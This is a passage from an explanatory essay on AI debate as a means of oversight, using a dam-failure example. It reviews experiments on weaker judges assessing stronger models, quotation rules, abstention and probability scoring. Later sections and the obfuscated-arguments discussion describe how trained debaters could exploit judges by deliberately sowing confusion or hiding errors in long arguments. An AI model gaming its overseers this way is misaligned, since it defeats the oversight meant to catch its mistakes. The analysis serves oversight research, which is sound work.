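The five contradictory verdicts show a different weakness. In each case, the judge reasoned that the claim was false and its passage markings agreed, but it entered "supported" as its verdict. The rule detected the contradiction and discarded everything the judge had worked out. Taking the verdict from the passage markings would have given the right answer all five times.

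The judge's own 15 abstentions resulted more from inferences it didn't make than from missing evidence. For example, it didn't rule out that a film described as science fiction was a horror film, and it didn't divide two stated numbers to check a percentage. Pavlíček and colleagues suggest that the judge applied a stricter standard of proof than the annotators. Their reading is tentative because a language model proposed the categories and nobody checked them independently.

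Across all 100 real-world claims, the rules reduced correct verdicts from 71 to 65. On the Wikipedia claims, they raised them from 149 to 150. The team had used all these claims while developing the system, so the figures may not hold for new ones.

The rules' effect on accuracy also depends on the judge. In a separate test with ten models, run before the team added the check on who said what, the rules removed 57 correct verdicts and produced 22. One model gained four correct verdicts overall, while another lost fifteen. Pavlíček and colleagues still don't recommend dropping such rules, because a verdict nobody can trace to a passage is of little use to a reader. They recommend recording the verdict before and after the rules apply, so that any loss of accuracy is visible.

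### Tasks that turn on reasoning

On some questions, the judge can see everything the debaters can, so quotations hardly matter and the difficulty is in working out what follows. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared these questions with ones that depend on a text the judge can't see, using nine tasks with 128 questions from each. In three tasks, an article was hidden from the judge and the debaters had a quotation tool. The other six tested subjects such as mathematics, logic and the interpretation of images, with nothing hidden. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and most of the judges were weaker models.

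Debate beat consultancy on every task, but this is a fairly easy comparison to win because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Debate also beat a judge answering alone, which is a harder test, when the article was hidden from the judge. A judge who could read the article did at least as well without debate. When nothing was hidden, debate gave the weaker judges little or no advantage. Kenton and colleagues suspect that training had prepared the judges more for answering questions directly than for assessing debates.

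The judges in that experiment are now very old models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* repeats the comparison with newer ones. A stronger model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, which requires inferring a rule from example grids. A critic, another copy of the stronger model, agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

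The critic helped in three of the five pairings of models. The gains were about 14 to 16 points on a scale that weighs correct and incorrect solutions equally, though one fell from 14 to 7 with simpler instructions. They came mainly from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. A second consultant didn't match the critic on the programming problems, so the benefit there doesn't seem to come from extra text or computation.

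In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It assessed solutions about as accurately as the judge did, so it had little to add. The judge also did less of its own checking. In a sample of correct verdicts, the smaller gpt-oss judge worked through the problem itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one. With a critic, it instead summarised the critic's view as if it were testimony. In the pairings where debate helped, judges usually tested the critic's claims, for example by trying an input that would make the program fail.

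With only five pairings, the experiment can't separate this habit from the models' general ability. But it shows that an argument without quotations can be verified if the judge can repeat the decisive step. A presumption for verified quotations would make no sense on these tasks, because an input that breaks the program is better evidence than any passage. Verification is harder in the dam debate, where the judge can't rerun the storm with the gate open.

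Training the debaters also risks teaching them to exploit the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes earlier work in which training with a weaker model as judge had this effect, although it also raised accuracy on mathematical reasoning.

### Splitting the argument into steps

An argument that the judge can't check as a whole may contain steps that they can. Debater A's argument has at least five:

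| Step | How the judge could check it |
|---|---|
| The operator sent the command to open the gate at 21:00. | A verified quotation |
| The reservoir then rose by 40 cm an hour until 23:30, as it had before. | Verified readings and subtraction |
| No more water than before flowed in during that time. | Readings from the river, if the file has them |
| An open gate would have slowed the rise. | The gate's capacity, if the file has it, and arithmetic |
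| The gate stayed shut because nobody had maintained it. | No direct check |

Suppose the dam's manual states that the open gate releases 100 cubic metres a second and that the reservoir covers one square kilometre. In an hour the gate would release 360,000 cubic metres, enough to lower the reservoir by 36 cm. With the gate open, the rise should therefore have slowed from 40 cm an hour to about 4 cm. The argument seemed at first to require an engineer, but this step can now be checked with only two quotations and a calculator. The last step still can't be verified, because a well-maintained gate can also jam.

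Research on mathematical reasoning supports this approach. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Lightman and colleagues found that training a model with feedback on each step worked significantly better than training it with feedback on the final answer alone. Iterated amplification, proposed in 2018, likewise has people supervise easy subtasks that together make up a hard one. But a step in a mathematical solution is often much easier to check than a step in an argument about what happened.

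Splitting a claim into questions can also lower accuracy. Pavlíček and colleagues tested a version of their fact-checker that planned up to four questions, such as who founded a company and then where that person was born. Before moving to the next question, the system had to support its answer with a quotation that the program could find in the source. Accuracy fell by 14 to 23 points compared with a single search. Much of the loss arose because the team counted the whole claim as wrong if one step failed, even though the judge still returned a verdict. A stronger model might do better than the small one they used, which often failed to produce the required format, but each added check would still give a correct argument another chance to fail on a technicality.

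A more basic problem is that splitting an argument doesn't always expose a mistake. In the prime-counting example, a false total always left a false half for the opponent to attack. But Debater A's steps are only probable, and a wrong conclusion can follow from steps that all look reasonable. A dishonest debater could exploit this with an argument so long that even an expert opponent who knows the conclusion is false can't find the faulty step. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem and have proposed forms of debate that reduce it, but the experiment with proposers and critics didn't test them. The researchers who ran that experiment hope that debate can break a vague judgement into small claims that a judge can assess, but say they haven't shown this.

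### Asking about the weakest step

Since space is limited, the judge can ask for support where it would matter most. Suppose the judge gives Debater A's five steps probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.95, 0.6 and 0.7, each assuming that the earlier steps hold. The whole argument then has a probability of about 0.39, the product of the five. If the manual raises the fourth step to 0.95, the product becomes 0.62. Raising the fifth step to 0.95 instead would give only 0.53. If evidence would raise either step to the same probability, the judge gains more by asking about the weaker one.

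The judge should ask about a step only if an answer is possible. Demanding a quotation to prove that no other fault jammed the gate would again be asking for impossible proof. It would be fairer to ask Debater B to name another fault and give evidence for it, and to ask Debater A what a jam caused by neglect would look like in the records.

There is little evidence that judges use questions well. Asking questions didn't help the human judges in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, and it had no significant benefit in a preliminary test with a model judge for the proposer and critic experiment. In the human-judged debates, questions that the honest debater ignored contributed to only 5% of the wrong verdicts, so unanswered questions were not the main obstacle. These judges could ask whatever they liked, so a better test of this remedy would make the judge rate every step and then ask about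 the lowest-rated one.

### Discounting a step without erasing it

If a step stays unverifiable, the judge can still give it some weight. Assume as before that a serviced gate would have opened and an unserviced one would have stuck. Let *s* be the probability that an open gate would have visibly slowed the rise. If the gate stuck, the reservoir was certain to keep rising at the same rate. If the gate opened, that would have happened only if Debater A is wrong about the effect of an open gate, which has probability 1 − *s*. The steady rise therefore has a likelihood ratio in favour of Debater A of

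1/(1 − *s*).

The log entry has a ratio of 3 in favour of Debater B. Starting from even odds, and assuming that the log and the water levels are independent once we know whether somebody serviced the gate, the judge gets:

| Probability that an open gate would slow the rise | Ratio for the water levels | Odds for Debater A after the log entry | Probability that A is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
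| 0.5 | 2 | 2 to 3 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 5 to 3 | 63% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 to 3 | 77% |

The strict rule, which makes the judge disregard any claim without a quotation, always gives the result in the top row. A judge who weighs both pieces of evidence should favour Debater A once *s* is above 2/3, so the argument can outweigh the log entry even if the judge isn't sure of the engineering.

Estimating *s* is the difficult part. A developer could look at debates on questions with known answers and count how often similar expert claims turned out to be true, especially claims that an informed opponent had contested. A judge's confidence is a less reliable guide. In Michael and colleagues' study, human judges were right 88% of the time when they were at least 95% confident in a debate verdict. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo sometimes stayed more than 98% confident even when swapping the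 order of the answers reversed its verdict.

Overconfidence is most harmful when *s* is close to 1, because raising *s* from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the ratio from 10 to 100. One safeguard is to cap *s* at 0.9 for any step that nobody can check, which limits the ratio for the water levels to 10. Debater A could still beat a log entry with a ratio of 3, but not a more reliable record with a ratio of 20. If the engineering was beyond doubt and the record was false, the cap would make Debater A lose a debate that A should have won.

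## What verdict to give when the dispute stays unresolved

In one version of the dam debate, Debater A's only evidence is a verified quotation about rust on the gate's lifting machinery, and Debater B's is a verified quotation about record rainfall. Nothing in the file shows whether the gate opened.

The quotations still carry a little weight. Suppose an inspection would find rust with probability 0.8 if poor maintenance caused the failure and 0.6 if it didn't, since most old gates have some rust. Suppose also that the storm would break the record with probability 0.4 if poor maintenance was the cause, because a neglected dam can fail in ordinary rain, and 0.8 if it wasn't. Starting from even odds, the odds that Debater A is right are

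1 × 0.8/0.6 × 0.4/0.8 = 2/3

which is a probability of 40%. The judge leans towards Debater B, but would be wrong four times in ten.

### Seven ways to end the debate

We assign a loss of 1 to a wrong verdict, 0 to a correct one, *c* to abstaining, *k* to another round of debate, and *r* to asking an engineer to examine the wreckage. We assume the engineer would be right 90% of the time.

| Option | What the judge does in the dam debate | Expected loss |
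|---|---|---|
| Fixed default side | Names the side that the rule favours | 0.4 if that is B, 0.6 if it is A |
| Coin toss | Names A or B at random | 0.5 |
| Judge's leaning | Names B | 0.4 |
| Stated probability | Reports 40% for A | Depends on what the reader does with it |
| Abstention | Names no winner | *c* |
| Another round | Asks for evidence that the file doesn't contain, then names B | *k* + 0.4 |
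| Referral | Sends the question to the engineer | *r* + 0.1 |

A fixed default is easy to announce in advance and makes sense when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. But the opposing side loses every question where proof is scarce, and debaters who know the default can exploit it. Readers may also mistake a default verdict for a finding. If the default is B, a default verdict means only that nobody has shown that poor maintenance caused the failure.

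A coin toss favours neither side, but it ignores what the judge has learned, and two judges with the same transcript and beliefs can return opposite verdicts. Ruling for the side the judge leans towards uses that information, but a verdict for B at 60% confidence then looks the same on the record as one at 99%.

A stated probability preserves that difference and lets readers judge for themselves how bad each possible error would be. It can also serve as a training signal. Michael and colleagues scored each debater on the judge's final probability for their answer, so nobody had to name a winner. The drawback is that somebody may still have to act on the probability. A regulator who reads "40%", for example, has to decide whether to inspect the gates on other dams.

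An abstention can unintentionally become a default verdict. If the regulator inspects other gates only after a finding of poor maintenance, abstaining has the same effect as a verdict for Debater B.

Another round would be a waste here because both debaters have already read the whole file. The engineer is a better choice if *r* + 0.1 is less than 0.4, that is, if the examination costs less than 30% of what a wrong verdict costs.

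### Too little evidence or evidence on both sides

A judge who names no winner should say why, because the reason affects what to do next. The rust and the rainfall are insufficient evidence because each is only slightly more probable under one answer than under the other. A photograph of the gate taken that night could settle the question.

Conflicting evidence can leave the judge as uncertain as no evidence would. If an inspector's report favors Debater A with a likelihood ratio of 9 and a maintenance log favors Debater B with the same ratio, the two cancel, and a judge who started at 50% ends at 50%. Someone who sees only the final probability can't tell whether the evidence conflicted or there was none.

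More searching may make up for insufficient evidence, but it won't necessarily resolve a conflict. Further copies of the report or the log wouldn't help the judge decide between them. A reason to think that one of the two documents is wrong, such as the inspector's footnote about unseen records, would help.

Xu puts the distinction more strongly, arguing that if a judge has evidence for both sides and returns a verdict for one, further retrieval cannot fix the mistake because nothing was missing. This is true of the judge's mistake, since the judge already had everything needed to notice the conflict, but a new document may still resolve the conflict itself.

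Some debate systems have a formal verdict for unresolved points. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) describes a system for questions with no agreed answer, such as whether free will exists. A separate model, the adjudicator, scores each challenge and each reply from 0 to 1. If the scores differ by less than a set threshold, the verdict is "unresolved", and the defender must add an open uncertainty to its written position before the next round. A defender that loses the exchange must weaken a claim instead.

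Calling a dispute unresolved when the debaters' scores are close keeps a record of what remains open, but it treats two strong arguments the same as two weak ones. With a threshold of 0.1, a dispute scored 0.90 to 0.85 is unresolved, and so is one scored 0.20 to 0.15. The scores also depend on the adjudicator's criteria. When Giovannelli and Kent had the adjudicator score logic alone, an empiricist debater scored higher than one who believed in the supernatural. When it scored ethics alone, the believer scored higher, although the arguments were similar.

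### When abstaining costs less than guessing

A judge with well-calibrated probabilities can work out when to abstain. Let *p* be the probability that Debater A is right, and let *m* be the higher of *p* and 1 − *p*. Naming the more probable answer has an expected loss of 1 − *m*, while abstaining costs *c*. Abstaining is better when

*c* < 1 − *m*

which rearranges to

*m* < 1 − *c*.

If *c* is 0.2, five abstentions are as bad as one wrong verdict, and the judge should abstain unless one answer is at least 80% likely to be right. If *c* is 0.5 or more, the judge should never abstain, because *m* can't be below 0.5. In the dam debate *m* is 0.6, so abstaining is better than naming Debater B if *c* is less than 0.4. Xu traces this rule to Chow's 1957 work on character recognition.

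When the two mistakes carry different losses, each verdict has its own threshold. With L_A and L_B as the losses from wrongly finding for A and for B, as before, finding for A beats abstaining when *p* > 1 − *c*/L_A, and finding for B beats abstaining when *p* < *c*/L_B. If the loss is 3 for wrongly blaming poor maintenance, 1 for wrongly clearing it and 0.5 for abstaining, the judge should find for A when *p* is above 83%, find for B when it is below 50%, and abstain in between. A judge who could not abstain would use a single threshold of 75%.

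*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* shows how abstaining when unsure would have changed human judges' results. People read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, picked one of two statements, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In a pooled sample, 61.3% of verdicts were correct. Keeping only those with a confidence of at least 85 raised accuracy to 75.0% but left just 27.6% of the verdicts.

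The discarded verdicts were still right about 56% of the time, so abstaining on them would have been worthwhile only if an abstention were less than 0.44 times as bad as a mistake. The judges' confidence ratings were also too high to use as probabilities. If *c* were 0.15, the rule would have judges answer when their confidence was 85% or higher, but these judges were wrong in a quarter of such cases, so they would have done better to abstain on those too.

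### Confident verdicts despite conflicting evidence

The abstention rule depends only on the judge's final probability, so it doesn't detect when a judge has become 96% confident by overlooking half the evidence. A judge who weighs all the evidence can also be at least that confident. If the report favored Debater A by a likelihood ratio of 99 and the log favored Debater B by a ratio of 3, a judge who started at even odds would end at 33 to 1 for Debater A despite the conflict.

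The rule also assumes that one of the two answers is correct. The claim about face masks and hypoxia, for example, may be true for some wearers and false for others. A judge who divides 100% between "true" and "false" cannot express that.

Xu tested how model judges handle such claims with AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims that annotators had labelled supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking enough evidence. The judges saw the evidence the annotators had collected and could use any of the four labels. If a judge answered "supported" or "refuted" on a claim labelled conflicting, Xu counted the answer as a Cherry-pick Override.

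A panel of three models, deciding by majority, did this on 28 of 150 claims. The table compares the panel with the four newer models, which each judged alone.

| Judge | Picked a side on conflicting claims (of 150) | Picked a side on insufficient evidence (of 35) | Picked a side on conflicting claims, neutral instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of three older models | 18.7% | 17.1% | not tested |
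| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 8.6% | 63.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 20.0% | 64.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 28.6% | 63.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 20.0% | 59.3% |

The judges also picked a side when evidence was insufficient, so the problem isn't limited to conflicting evidence. Only 35 claims were labeled as having insufficient evidence, so the percentages for them are imprecise. Xu built a second set of claims by combining contradictory sentences from different versions of Wikipedia pages. On that set, three of the four newer judges picked a side more often when evidence was insufficient than when it conflicted.

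The last column shows how much the instructions matter. The standard instructions included a long explanation of when to answer "conflicting", a rule against reducing a mixed case to "refuted", and three worked examples. When Xu replaced these with a one-clause description of each label, every judge picked a side on around six in ten of the conflicting claims. Adding an "unresolved" option to a debate therefore doesn't ensure that the judge will use it when it applies.

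Requiring a confidence of at least 0.9 would have blocked 12 of the panel's 28 overrides, but also 13 of its 78 correct verdicts on claims with evidence on one side. The panel's average confidence was 0.90 on the overrides and 0.93 on those correct verdicts.

Xu then gave the four newer judges the same evidence in a new conversation, without showing them their earlier verdicts. They had to indicate whether it contained both material support and material refutation, and quote a passage for each. GPT-5.6 Terra identified the conflict in 29 of its 44 overrides, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. These two models reported a conflict in only 7.5% and 11.6%, respectively, of the one-sided claims they had judged correctly.

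The results for gpt-oss-120b and Mistral Small 4 don't count, because these models often didn't report a conflict when asked the same question, even where they had already answered "conflicting". For the other two, the test shows that they could recognise most of the conflicts when asked directly, but not that they had noticed them while reaching a verdict.

Making the judge list the evidence on each side before deciding helped only partly. GPT-5.6 Terra's overrides fell from 29% to 18%, but the share of one-sided claims it wrongly called conflicting rose from 9% to 20%. In this sample, that meant 17 fewer overrides and 11 new mistakes. Overrides fell by eight or nine percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 and gpt-oss-120b, while Mistral Small 4 didn't improve.

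Majority voting hid some of the conflicts that panel members had noticed. In 13 of the 27 overrides for which Xu had all three votes, one member had voted "conflicting" and the other two outvoted it. Letting a single "conflicting" vote block the verdict would have reduced the overrides from 28 to 15, but accuracy on one-sided claims would have fallen from 78% to 67%.

Nobody has independently validated the dataset's "conflicting" labels. Xu had two people review 20 claims and decide which conflicts a judge should leave unresolved. One chose three claims and the other chose two, with none in common. The percentages therefore measure how often judges depart from the dataset's labels, and some of those departures may be reasonable. The results from the new conversations are slightly more reliable because the judges themselves quoted evidence on both sides, though the evidence on one side may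 still have been much stronger.

### Verdicts without the evidence

Insufficient evidence is easier to test than conflicting evidence, because an experimenter can remove the evidence. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) did this for 300 AVeriTeC claims in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* For each claim, they withheld the annotators' evidence and gave the judge only passages written for other claims on similar subjects.

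The smaller of two Qwen 3.5 judges still decided 43 of the 300 claims, and the larger one decided 21. These counts aren't error rates, because a passage written for another claim may happen to be relevant and a model may already know the answer. 27 of the smaller judge's verdicts and 17 of the larger one's matched the dataset's labels. But a reader who assumed those verdicts rested on the supplied evidence would often have been wrong.

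Checking that quotations were genuine didn't solve the problem. The team also tested a procedure in which two roles proposed quotations, a program confirmed that they were genuine, and a third role judged what each one showed. With the smaller model in every role, the procedure decided 38 claims. It rejected the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals based on a passage about a prank website called React 365, whose only connection to the claim was the number.

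A judge can also abstain too readily. When Pavlíček and colleagues included the annotators' evidence, the larger judge answered "not enough information" on 151 claims, compared with 93 for the smaller one. One claim named two men jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the sentences but didn't name the men, so the larger judge abstained. The smaller judge accepted the claim, as the annotators had.

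Overall, the larger judge was right on 156 claims and the smaller one on 186, but which is better depends on the cost of abstaining. Leaving aside a few failed replies, the smaller judge gave 50 wrong verdicts and the larger one 28. If every answer of "not enough information" costs *c*, their total losses are 50 + 93*c* and 28 + 151*c*. These are equal when

*c* = (50 − 28)/(151 − 93) ≈ 0.38.

The smaller judge is better if the penalty for abstaining is higher than that, and the larger one is better if it is lower. This calculation penalizes every abstention, including those the annotators agreed with. The difference between the judges may not be due to size, because the team developed the instructions using the smaller model.

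### Scoring a judge's stated probability

Judges who report probabilities need a reason to report them honestly. Michael and colleagues gave each judge a score of

log₂(*q*) − 0.05*t*

where *q* is the final probability that the judge gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times they chose to continue the debate. The best possible score is 0, for a judge who is immediately certain of the correct answer.

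Take a judge who thinks both answers are equally likely. Reporting 50% scores log₂(0.5) = −1 whichever answer is right. Reporting 90% for one of them scores −0.15 if it is right and −3.32 if it is wrong, so the average is

0.5 × (−0.15) + 0.5 × (−3.32) ≈ −1.74.

Pretending to be sure therefore lowers the judge's score by 0.74 points on average. Misreporting also lowers the average score at other levels of belief. If the judge believes an answer has probability *b* and reports *x*, the expected score is *b* log₂(*x*) + (1 − *b*) log₂(1 − *x*), which is highest when *x* = *b*.

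Another round is worth having only if it raises the judge's expected score by more than the 0.05 deducted for it. At even odds, the expected score is −1. A round that would leave the judge 60% confident in one answer or the other would raise it to −0.97, a gain of only 0.03. To break even, the round would have to leave the judge about 63% confident.

Judges' scores averaged −0.89 in debates between people, −1.24 in consultancies with people, −1.20 in debates with GPT-4, and −1.16 in consultancies with GPT-4. In the last three conditions, they would have scored better on average by reporting 50% at the start and reading nothing.

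That seems odd, because judges of human consultancies were right 74% of the time. A judge that accurate who always reported 74% confidence would average about −0.83 before penalties for length. These consultancies lasted four rounds on average, so the penalties lowered the score by no more than about 0.2. Most of the remaining loss must have come from poorly chosen probabilities, especially high confidence in wrong answers, so a judge can usually pick the right answer and still state poor probabilities.

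### Judges who stopped too early

Even though judges could report doubt, they often ended debates before the debaters had answered each other. A quarter of wrong verdicts came after a single round. Another 8% came from judges who switched sides and immediately ended the debate, so neither debater could respond to their new reasoning.

The penalty for another round was too small to justify much of the early stopping. A judge who is 80% confident has an expected score of −0.72. If one more round would leave them 85% confident in either answer, their expected score would be −0.61, a gain of 0.11 for a penalty of 0.05. But a judge who is 99% confident can expect to gain at most 0.08 from any amount of further debate. An overconfident judge will therefore stop early, believing they are following the incentive correctly.

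Making the judge wait for a second round, as Michael and colleagues suggest, would help when the debaters still have something to say, but not in the case of the rust and the rainfall. They hope that a stated probability will let the method "fail gracefully" in a stalemate, but note that judges are still overconfident when they give the highest probabilities.

### Finding a better judge

Referring the dispute to another judge is worthwhile only if the new judge has knowledge, tools or time that the old one lacked. Model size alone is a poor guide, as the two Qwen judges show. A second judge who reads the same quotations about rust and rainfall is unlikely to learn much more, but an engineer can examine the gate.

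One procedure can also supply a verdict when another abstains. In the main test by Pavlíček and colleagues, the procedure with quotations and several roles was right on only 164 claims, because it abstained on 132. Replacing each abstention with the single judge's verdict raised the total to 195, which is nine more than the judge got right alone, a gain at the edge of statistical significance. Asking the same judge five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and taking the majority verdict gave 196 at a similar cost.

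People may gain more from judging as a group. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* combined people's separate verdicts into a vote weighted by confidence. The groups were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. Accuracy did not improve further when group members discussed the debate before giving their final answers. An unresolved debate could therefore go to several people who vote independently, although this would take more of the human time that debate is meant to save.

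### How a forced choice hides a default

Many debates give the judge neither a way to abstain nor a rule for unresolved questions. The judge's prior belief then decides the close cases. If the judge starts with probability *π* that Debater A is right, Debater B wins only if the evidence favours B by a ratio of more than

*π*/(1 − *π*).

If the judge starts at even odds, any evidence favoring B is enough for B to win. If the judge starts at 90% for A, the likelihood ratio in favor of B must exceed 9. A then wins if the debaters produce nothing useful, so B has the burden of persuasion even though nobody assigned it.

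Two judges can agree about the evidence from the rust and the rainfall and still return opposite verdicts, because they start from different odds. Both multiply the odds for Debater A by 2/3. A judge who starts at even odds ends at 40% for A and names B. A judge who believes that poor maintenance causes 80% of dam failures starts at odds of 4 to 1 for A, ends at 4 × 2/3 = 8/3, or 73%, and names A.

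The second judge isn't necessarily wrong. If four in five similar failures do come from poor maintenance, ignoring that would be a mistake. But nobody who reads the verdict can tell whether it came from the debate or from the judge's previous opinion.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested how far debate can overcome such opinions. It covered ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. Someone who believes these aircraft never existed will probably also believe that American policy in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research. About half the human judges began with a correct general belief and half with a false one. All had to choose between two specific statements before and after the debate.

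Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate, worse than a coin toss, to 57.6% afterwards. When a single consultant replaced the debaters, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. Debate seems to have corrected some of the judges' false beliefs, but more than four in ten verdicts were still wrong. The team wrote the statements itself and didn't have experts check them.

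The results for model judges were mixed. Without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved after debate and Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, while the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. In other runs, the judge's instructions included a true or false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false one. The judge nearly always followed the belief it had been given, although averaging these results makes it look like it was guessing at random.

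Other models responded differently to a false belief. GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The instructions may explain part of this, because under them the judge had to answer from the assigned point of view but also revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept its answer may have been following the instructions, so these runs are weaker evidence about beliefs models already have.

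Adding models to a panel doesn't remove a prior they share. In panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, the majority's assigned belief usually determined the vote, and going from three judges to seven made no significant difference. Requiring three copies to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, mainly because discussion led panels with a correct majority to abandon the right answer.

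A simple precaution is to ask the judge for a probability both before and after the debate, and to publish both. The judge who thinks most dam failures come from poor maintenance would then go from 80% to 73%, and the other judge from 50% to 40%. Both changes reflect a likelihood ratio of 3 to 2 in favour of Debater B, so a reader could see that the debate had slightly favoured B even where the verdict went to A.

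## How a known default changes what debaters do

A developer who compares rules for unresolved debates by testing them on old transcripts may underestimate how much the choice matters. If only 20 of 1,000 transcripts ended unresolved, the choice can change at most 20 verdicts, so every rule will look about equally good. But a debater trained to win will learn to leave questions open if that helps it win. After training, the same rule might decide hundreds of every 1,000 debates.

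### When confusion pays

Suppose the debater with the wrong answer wins 20% of the time if it engages with the opponent's case. It could instead confuse the issue, for example by raising technical objections that nobody has room to work through. Half the debates then stay unresolved, and it still wins 20% of the rest. If a win pays 1, a loss pays 0 and an unresolved debate pays *d*, confusion pays on average

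0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × *d* = 0.1 + 0.5*d*.

| Rule for unresolved debates | Wrong side wins by engaging | Wrong side wins by confusing | Correct verdicts if it takes the better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default favours the wrong side | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Coin toss | 20% | 35% | 65% |
| Default goes against the wrong side | 20% | 10% | 80% |

If the judge abstains on unresolved debates and an abstention is worth *a*, confusion is better when 0.1 + 0.5*a* > 0.2, that is, when *a* is above 0.2.

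That threshold doesn't depend on how often the confusion works. Let *q* be the debater's chance of winning by engaging, and *u* the share of debates that it can leave unresolved. Confusion pays if

(1 − *u*)*q* + *ud* > *q*

which simplifies to *d* > *q*. A debater that can confuse only one debate in twenty still gains by trying, as long as the attempt doesn't hurt its chances in the other nineteen. A better judge also makes confusion more tempting. If the wrong side wins only 5% of the time by engaging, any payment above 0.05 for an unresolved debate is enough.

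The side that the default favours can gain from confusion even when it is right. Suppose unresolved debates go to Debater A, and that when both debaters engage, A wins 80% of the time if it is right and 20% if it is wrong. Suppose also that A's attempts to confuse a debate leave it unresolved half the time, whether or not A is right, and otherwise don't affect the result. Confusion then raises A's win rate to 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 90% when it is right and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 60% when it is wrong, so A uses it in every debate. A verdict for A now has a likelihood ratio of only 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 in favour of A's answer, compared with 0.8/0.2 = 4 if both debaters had engaged. Readers who learned how much to trust such verdicts before the debaters were trained would now trust them too much.

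A developer could try to remove the temptation by giving each debater a reward below 0.2 when the judge abstains. That isn't possible if the rewards must always add up to 1, as in ordinary win-or-lose debates, because an equal split gives each debater 0.5. Giving both debaters nothing would work in this example, but then both would want to keep the judge from abstaining. The debater with the correct answer might leave out a true but complicated point because it could make the judge abstain.

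### Who caused the confusion

Ruling against whoever confused the issue is an obvious remedy, but it works only if the judge blames the right debater more than 80% of the time in debates they couldn't follow. If the judge identifies the debater responsible with probability *g*, the wrong side wins 0.1 + 0.5(1 − *g*) of its debates by confusing, which is less than 20% only if *g* is above 0.8.

A debater with a correct argument that takes many steps can look very similar to one who uses many steps to hide a mistake, perhaps in an argument so complex that even an informed opponent can't refute it. Each will accuse the other of muddying the question, which gives the judge another claim to assess. A judge who often blames the wrong debater will teach honest debaters to avoid complicated arguments, even correct ones.

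A judge can apply a fixed default without blaming either debater, but the default harms the debater it goes against when that debater is right. If Debater B loses every unresolved debate, Debater A can create confusion when B is right, and B wins only 40% of those debates instead of 80%.

This may be acceptable if the two mistakes are very unequal. Suppose each answer is right half the time, wrongly finding for A has a loss of 3, and wrongly finding for B has a loss of 1. These are the average losses once the debaters have adapted:

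| Rule | Wrong verdicts when B is right | Wrong verdicts when A is right | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unresolved debates go to A | 60% | 10% | 0.95 |
| Coin toss | 35% | 35% | 0.70 |
| Unresolved debates go to B | 10% | 60% | 0.45 |
| No confusion | 20% | 20% | 0.40 |

A default for B causes only slightly more loss than if nobody confused anything, but most of its mistakes harm people who would have benefited from a correct verdict for A. If wrong verdicts for A and for B caused equal losses, either fixed default would cause exactly as much loss as the coin toss.

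### What a judge can infer from silence

Economists have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which interested parties can hide evidence but can't forge it. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that competition between such parties may be unnecessary to bring out everything relevant if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and knows enough about the facts at issue and what each party wants.

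A sophisticated judge can draw a sceptical conclusion from a debater's silence. Suppose a dam's file contains a certificate grading the spillway gate from 1 to 5, with every grade equally likely. Only Debater B can quote it, and B wants the judge to think the gate was in good order.

1. If the judge treated silence as an average grade of 3, B would quote a 4 or a 5.
2. Silence would then mean a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so B would also quote a 3.
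3. Silence would then mean a 1 or a 2, which average 1.5, so B would quote a 2.
4. Only a 1 is left, so the judge should treat silence as the worst possible grade.

This works only if the judge knows that the certificate exists, that B has it and which grades would help B. With two opposed debaters, the judge needs to know less. *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives* (Demougin and Fluet, 2007) explains this result by noting that any evidence will favour one party or the other, so one of them will want to disclose it. The paper assumes that both parties have access to all the evidence and that submitting it costs little compared with what is at stake.

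Two AI debaters that have read the same file come close to meeting the assumption about access. Their interests are directly opposed, and the quotation tool stops them from inventing passages. But a debater can quote only 250 characters a turn, so one that doesn't mention a document may have found a better use for the space. The result also covers only evidence that a party can prove, so it doesn't guarantee that a judge will recognise a correct piece of engineering reasoning among several false ones.

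Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, drops the assumption that the judge knows what each party knows. In the paper's model, an arbitrator decides how much a defendant should pay a plaintiff. Each party can prove the facts it reveals, but the arbitrator can't verify how much each party knows. Silence could therefore mean concealment or ignorance, so the sceptical argument no longer works. In the equilibrium Shin analyses, each party discloses only the facts that help it, and the arbitrator takes into account how well informed each party is likely to be.

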